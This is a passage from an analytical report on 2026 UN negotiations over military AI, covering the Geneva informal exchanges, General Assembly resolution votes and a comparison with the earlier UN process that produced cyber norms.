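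Her argument shows why access to technology alone would not close the gap. Humanitarian law requires a state to use its weapons lawfully, no matter who built them. A government that cannot inspect a system, or must rely on the manufacturer to interpret its failures, has little basis for judging whether it can use that system lawfully. Capacity-building also appeals to sponsors of a UN process because it gives countries without military AI programmes a practical reason to attend. Those countries hold a large share of the votes in the General Assembly.

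### What the meeting produced

Proposals in the session on responses ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and participants reached no consensus. Klare reports that they largely agreed further consultations would be useful. Most states wanted a new UN process, and many of them preferred an OEWG. Song Si-Jin, the South Korean ambassador, proposed that governments spend the following months considering options for the General Assembly's autumn session.

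UNODA, rather than the participants, was to write the summary. This meant that delegations could speak without having to defend every sentence of an agreed text, but also that no government agreed to anything new in Geneva.

### Human rights and companies

The most detailed criticism of the talks came from three lawyers and campaigners: Chantal Joris of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, and Ilia Siatitsa and Tomaso Falchetta of Privacy International. They welcomed the attempt to look beyond LAWS, but thought the official sessions had neglected human rights law and the role of companies, and had wrongly considered military AI in isolation.

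They object to this separation on the grounds that armed forces increasingly use the same general-purpose models and cloud services as civilian customers. They therefore want governments to build on existing AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and General Assembly resolution 78/265 (2024), which calls on states to refrain from using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR also advised delegations in Geneva to start from existing frameworks.

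The examples are weaker support than they appear. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, the Council of Europe convention excludes national defence, and resolution 78/265 covers only non-military AI. Governments left armed forces out deliberately, so they are unlikely to accept these rules as existing guidance for military AI. The texts are still useful models for new rules, especially on documentation and oversight, where military and civilian systems raise much the same technical problems.

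The argument about human rights law is stronger. Joris and colleagues found that most delegations affirmed that this law applies, but then spent their time on humanitarian law and rarely asked what rights such as privacy would require. Their main example is the data that military systems learn from, which may include facial images, other biometric records and patterns of movement that a state has gathered through mass surveillance. Delegations in Geneva mostly discussed such data as a technical input that might be of poor quality, and seldom asked whether the state had a legal basis for collecting it.

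India, Russia and the United States had all resisted references to human rights law in 2025. One of India's objections was that humanitarian law governs armed conflict. But research, procurement and the collection of training data largely take place outside armed conflict, where human rights law applies. A government could accept India's argument and still have to address human rights in data collection. India's other objection, that human rights are outside the First Committee's remit, would remain.

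Joris and colleagues attribute this neglect more to the setting than to the agenda. UNODA mentioned human rights law in two of the three life-cycle sessions and asked how states could design systems consistent with it, but this was a disarmament meeting, and most of the invited speakers specialised in humanitarian law. Representatives of the UN human rights office and civil society groups raised the subject at side events, which were not part of the official debate. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* set out the organisation's recommendations for the meeting.

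The agenda also asked about the private sector's part in designing safe systems and invited firms to demonstrate products that serve peace and security. Yet the discussion was almost entirely about states' obligations, with little attention to their duty to regulate suppliers. Joris and colleagues suggest adding human rights conditions to public procurement. They also refer to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should identify and prevent harm caused by their own operations and business relationships. Procurement conditions are more promising because a defence ministry can enforce a contract, whereas the Guiding Principles are not binding.

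### UNIDIR's new centre

On 17 June, the last day of the talks, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, a permanent platform in Geneva for research, dialogue and capacity-building. The centre then held a two-day conference on AI, security and ethics. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, said in October that all five major nuclear powers had funded the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

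The United States decided to fund the centre even though it had boycotted the informal exchanges that same week. These decisions are compatible because a research institute poses little risk to a government that fears UN control. It can convene experts and publish guidance, but it cannot adopt a resolution or create a mandate. These limits also mean that the centre cannot replace talks between states.

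In October, UNIDIR announced three further projects within the centre. One is a forum for governments, companies and researchers, though Geiss was vague about what it would do. Another deals with the use of AI by armed groups, which he said already use it to plan operations and organise supplies. The third is a set of voluntary guidelines for responsible conduct by industry, which UNIDIR is drafting in consultation with defence technology firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors. This is probably the catalogue of voluntary measures for companies that UN representatives had agreed in A Coruña to develop. The guidelines are meant to follow international law and protect human rights, so they would meet part of the criticism about companies, but they would not oblige any state to regulate its suppliers.

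### The third resolution

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved the third Dutch and Korean resolution with 171 votes in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The article calls this the only UN resolution of its kind. That is true of military AI as a whole, but the General Assembly has also adopted texts on LAWS and on AI in nuclear command and control.

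The sponsors had to decide at an awkward time, because the First Committee would finish with its drafts before the parties to the CCW were due to consider the future of the GGE on LAWS on 16–20 November. Just Security had written in July that states could either start a new process in October without knowing whether it would help or hinder the talks on LAWS, or wait and lose momentum. Many delegations were also tired, having recently staffed UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. A dialogue was a plausible compromise, since it kept discussion going without the name or the expectations of a working group. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) later reported that the CCW conference had ended with an agreement on more talks.

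"Structured dialogue" is not an established type of UN body like a GGE or an OEWG, so the name is little guide to how much weight it would carry. It would differ significantly from the June meeting if it had a series of sessions, a fixed list of topics and, above all, a duty to agree on recommendations. A dialogue in which participants only exchange views will be a longer version of the informal exchanges. If they must adopt recommendations, the decision rule becomes crucial, because requiring consensus would make Russia more likely to take part but also allow it to block the result.

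Twenty-two of the UN's 193 members opposed the text, abstained or did not vote. The United States was very probably among them, given its rejection of UN efforts to control AI and its absence from Geneva. Russia had softened its view of a dialogue but still objected to the word "responsible", as it had since 2024.

The plenary was already acting on First Committee texts in early December. On 4 December, Beijing time, it adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology, according to *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua (万 and 曹, 2026). No plenary result for the military AI text was known by 5 December.

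### Three years of votes

These are the votes on the three resolutions, listed as for–against–abstaining. The two records of the 2025 committee vote differ on the number in favour.

| Year | First Committee | Members not voting | Plenary | Members not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 165–2–6 | 20 | 159–2–5 | 27 |
| 2025 | 163–5–5 or 166–5–5 | 20 or 17 | 167–5–5 | 16 |
| 2026 | 171 in favour | Not known | Not known by 5 December | Not known |

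Support in the plenary rose by eight votes between 2024 and 2025 because more members voted. Eleven more members took part in 2025, while the number voting against or abstaining rose by three. Changes of position reduced the gain. Argentina, Israel and the United States all withdrew their support. Ethiopia moved at least partly the other way, since it abstained in 2024 but neither voted against nor abstained in 2025.

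The 171 votes in favor in 2026 are best compared with the earlier committee votes, because attendance differs between the committee and the full Assembly. Support rose by five or eight votes from 2025, depending on which record is used. At least 17 members did not vote in committee in 2025, so higher attendance alone could again explain the increase. If the ten governments that voted against the second resolution or abstained all did the same in 2026, only twelve members did not vote.

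The number of votes in favour can grow only a little, because most governments that take part in these votes already support the resolutions. Votes from a few more small delegations would not make up for the loss of the United States, which sponsored the first text and whose armed forces are among the leading users of the technology.

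## Could this become a norm-making process like the one on cyber?

The General Assembly has already turned one yearly resolution into a set of norms. In 1998 Russia introduced a draft resolution on information and telecommunications in the context of international security, which the Assembly adopted without a vote as resolution 53/70. It invited states to send the Secretary-General their views, including on basic definitions and possible international principles, and asked him for a report. The Assembly's work on military AI began in much the same way 26 years later.

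### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

The cyber norms took 17 years. The first GGE, with 15 experts, met in 2004 and 2005 but could not agree on a report. From 2005 to 2008 the United States was the only country to vote against the yearly resolution. The 2005 text, resolution 60/45, nevertheless scheduled a second GGE for 2009. That group included an American expert, and in 2010 it agreed on a short report that recommended further dialogue on norms. By then the US administration had changed, and the United States co-sponsored the 2010 resolution.

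In 2013 a third group agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of these technologies. The fourth group, with 20 experts, produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015. Under three of them, states should not:

- knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts;
- damage critical infrastructure in breach of their legal obligations;
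- harm another country's computer emergency response teams.

The other eight norms ask states to cooperate on security, consider all relevant information after an incident, exchange information on criminal and terrorist use, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, respond to requests for help, secure supply chains and report vulnerabilities responsibly. In December 2015 the Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 without a vote, calling on all states to be guided by the report.

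The next group failed to agree in 2017, mainly on how the law on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applies. The process split in 2018, when Russia obtained an OEWG by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, and the United States obtained another GGE by 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions. Many governments voted for both. Both groups reached consensus in 2021 and kept the eleven norms. A second OEWG adopted its final report in July 2025, after negotiations that Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes as intense.

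That report provided for a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, open to all states and deciding by consensus. It was to hold an organisational session by March 2026 and plenary sessions every year after that. It would also have two thematic groups and be reviewed every five years. States therefore no longer have to renew the cyber talks every few years.

### Why cyber norms were possible, and whether states comply

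The main rivals each wanted something from the cyber talks. Russia hoped for a new treaty, while the United States and its allies wanted confirmation that existing law applied. Voluntary norms gave neither side all it wanted but let both keep their positions. The Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) were also small enough to bargain over wording in private, and all five permanent members of the Security Council had seats.

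Compliance is much weaker. On 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one. No UN body rules on such cases. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* reported that many states in the 2025 First Committee described attacks they had suffered, and that everyone welcomed the permanent mechanism even as cyberspace was becoming a zone of conflict. The second OEWG set up a directory of national contacts for use in a crisis. The norms give victims an agreed standard to invoke, but there is little sign that they restrain a government determined to attack.

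Norms on military AI would be even harder to monitor than norms on cyber operations. Victims of a cyberattack notice when it cuts their power, but outsiders can rarely tell whether an army tested its targeting software before using it.

### How far the comparison holds

| | Cyber | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| First resolution | 1998, led by Russia | 2024, led by the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea |
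| States' views | Reports from 1999 | Report in 2025 |
| First talks | GGE, 2004–2005 | Informal exchanges, 2026 |
| First norms | 2015 | None so far |
| Opposition among major powers | United States, 2005–2008 | Russia; United States since 2025 |
| Agreed definition | None | None |
| Separate related talks | Cybercrime | LAWS |

The military AI track is not behind the pace of the cyber track. It had a new round of talks in its third year, while the cyber track had no expert group until its sixth.

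The lack of a definition matters more for AI than it did for cyber. The cyber experts never agreed on how to define their subject, and Russia's preferred term, "information security", also covered the content of information, which Western governments did not want to treat as a threat. But the experts could name things to protect, such as power grids and emergency response teams, without defining cyberspace. A norm on testing military AI applies to the software itself, so while the boundary of the military domain is unsettled, a government could avoid the norm by saying that its system is not military.

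A greater difficulty is that Russia and the United States both oppose new norms on military AI, though for different reasons. In the cyber talks, they disagreed about which rules to have, so they could trade concessions. The sponsors of the AI resolutions have no obvious concession to offer a government that opposes any new rules.

### What states want, and what Russia proposed

Two accounts of the June talks in Geneva appear to conflict. Vestner and Cleobury reported in Just Security that most states wanted a UN process, and that many of those wanted an OEWG. Joris and colleagues saw general agreement on further exchanges, but no consensus on where the conversation should go next.

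Both accounts can be right, because a majority of states could favour an OEWG without there being a consensus, and states that wanted "a process" did not necessarily support a working group. Neither account gives a count. Vestner and Cleobury favour an OEWG, which may have influenced their reading, but they also report that several states said its mandate would need careful thought and should cover specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. The sponsors' decision in October to propose a structured dialogue suggests that support for an OEWG was broad but not firm. The sponsors could probably have won a vote on one, though with a smaller majority than they were used to.

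Russia wants the UNDC to take up military AI. In 2025 it proposed using the UNDC's Working Group 2, which was already discussing emerging technologies, and argued that this would avoid "blurring" the topic. The Russian Federation (2026) discussed the choice of forum again in its working paper for Geneva. Its delegation also said that the UNDC could agree on practical guiding principles for military AI, although the government had earlier called even voluntary norms premature.

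The proposal offers less than it seems to, because the UNDC decides by consensus and went from 1999 to 2017 without agreeing on any recommendations. The United States had also just kept emerging technologies off the UNDC's agenda, so Vestner and Cleobury suspect that Russia made the proposal partly out of mischief. Still, Russia is not alone in preferring an existing body. In *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, recalls that other delegations had raised the UNDC during the negotiations on resolution 80/58.

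| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEWG | All UN members | Usually by consensus; the Assembly can allow votes | One state can block, or major powers stay away |
| Small GGE | 15 to 25 states in the cyber groups | Consensus | Leaves out most of the UN |
| UNDC | All UN members | Consensus | Long record of deadlock; American opposition |
| Continued dialogue | All UN members, possibly with outside experts | May have nothing to decide | May produce only a summary |

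A small GGE would most closely match the conditions in which states wrote the cyber norms. But it would be hard to justify now because the Dutch and Korean governments have presented their resolution as a way to include countries that the earlier initiatives left out. The United States might also refuse to take part.

Continued dialogue is the easiest option to adopt, partly because it commits nobody to anything. According to Ong, delegations in 2025 wanted assurances that the exchanges would not prejudice their future positions, and one wanted them to have no official status. Someone also suggested a series of webinars. The sponsors settled on "exchanges" because the word was broad enough for most delegations, but Russia and the United States were not persuaded.

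### Autonomous weapons and the overlap problem

The UN's work on LAWS is the strongest reason for caution about expecting a process like the one on cyber. Austria has led yearly Assembly resolutions on the subject since 2023. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General, and the second, which 166 states supported in December 2024, led to consultations in New York. In the third, the Assembly called on the CCW parties to complete their work on elements of an instrument, but created no new process of its own. In 2026, 163 states backed the latest text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The military AI track has so far followed much the same path, a year behind.

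In November 2026 the CCW Review Conference extended the LAWS talks by two years. The 128 parties agreed to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument, as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports. Some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. The parties did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. Midway through the conference, however, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

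Opponents of an OEWG can now argue that the Assembly should wait until 2028 rather than distract from this work. But the decision also settles whether the LAWS talks will continue and roughly for how long, which had troubled the sponsors in October. An OEWG could leave autonomous weapons to the CCW and work on decision-support software, procurement and testing. That division would be impossible to maintain on human control, which is central to both subjects. States disappointed with the CCW would be tempted to reopen the question in a forum where they might win a vote, and the large military powers would suspect them of trying to do so.

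### Crowded calendars, absent powers and the veto

The complaint that there are too many groups is partly about duplication and partly about staff. The Global Commission's report, published by HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, offers a good reply on duplication. It argues that different forums can handle technical standards, political negotiation and the development of norms, and reinforce one another if governments coordinate them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, likewise describes a many-sided subject that needs an equally varied response. But coordination does little for a mission with one disarmament diplomat, which a narrow mandate with few meeting days would help more.

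Ong questions whether disarmament diplomacy suits the subject, because it has traditionally sought to restrict weapons, while defence ministries want to adopt AI quickly. She wants defence officials to take part in the talks, since they know what their forces could accept, and she sees defence conferences as a fallback if the UN talks fail. Such conferences might well produce useful cooperation on testing, but mostly among governments that already trust one another. The sponsors turned to the UN because of that limitation.

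The cyber history gives some reason to think the process could survive the absence of the United States. The Assembly kept passing its yearly cyber resolution despite four American votes against it, and a later administration came back. Vestner and Cleobury similarly argue that a process is universal if every state can join, even if some choose not to. But during its years of opposition, the United States still sent an expert to the group that the cyber resolution created, whereas in 2026 it stayed away from the military AI talks altogether. An OEWG could start without the United States and let it join later, but any norms adopted in the meantime would lack the consent of a leading military user of AI.

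Vestner and Cleobury suggest that a promise to decide by consensus might bring both powers closer. The CCW result in November shows the drawback of consensus. Without such a promise, an OEWG can move faster but can lose the states it most needs. In August 2016, an OEWG on nuclear disarmament recommended negotiations on a ban by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions, after the nuclear-armed states had stayed away. The negotiations produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons the following year, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

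### An example: a norm on legal reviews

Legal reviews are a good test because states disagree about them less than about human control. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. China and Russia are parties to the Protocol, while India and the United States are not, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. It is less clear whether the duty covers software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons.

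The sponsors could propose that states should review whether any AI system that supports decisions on the use of force complies with international humanitarian law and human rights law, both before deploying it and after a major update.

In a yearly resolution, this paragraph would need only a majority of those voting for or against. It would almost certainly pass, since only Iran and Russia opposed the paragraph on safeguards and human judgment in 2024. India could abstain on the paragraph and still support the resolution, as it did in 2025. Russia and the United States would probably vote no and later deny that the norm reflects any general agreement. The wording would stay intact, including the part about updates. That part matters because a new version of a model can behave differently from the one the lawyers examined.

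In an OEWG that works by consensus, India would have to accept the reference to human rights law, have it removed or block the text. Russia would want each state to choose its own method of review. Other governments might resist the requirement to repeat a review, which could be expensive if suppliers update their software every month. The likely result is a recommendation that states, in accordance with their existing obligations, consider reviewing new military applications of AI through national procedures. Egypt would find that too weak and might block it.

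The weaker sentence could still be more useful than the stronger one if Russia accepted it, because other governments could then ask Moscow how it carries out its reviews. They would have little standing to do so under a norm that Russia had voted against. The cyber norm on critical infrastructure has a similar qualification about existing obligations, and states have since built on it. A sensible OEWG would first seek consensus on such a sentence and leave the disputed parts to a summary in the chair's name, as the first cyber OEWG did with proposals that lacked agreement.

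### Would Russia propose a rival text?

The cyber talks deadlocked in 2017, which led to two competing resolutions a year later. A vote in November 2026 shows that Russia is still willing to force a vote over AI. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI in development. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks had taken place. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Japan, Norway and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

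Russia's draft received 79 votes, which shows that Russia can win a majority over Western opposition, but its cyber OEWG received 119. The draft was also helped by its subject, which appealed to developing countries that want access to civilian technology. A rival text on military AI would have to compete with a resolution that 171 states had just supported.

A Russian draft on military AI is therefore possible but unlikely while the sponsors offer only a dialogue. In 2018 Russia wanted a new body to pursue its own rules for cyberspace, but on military AI it mainly wants to prevent others from writing rules. A Russian draft would become more likely if the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea proposed an OEWG that could decide by vote. Russia would most likely respond with a text sending the subject to the UNDC, and states that dislike choosing sides could vote for both proposals, as many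 did on cyber in 2018.
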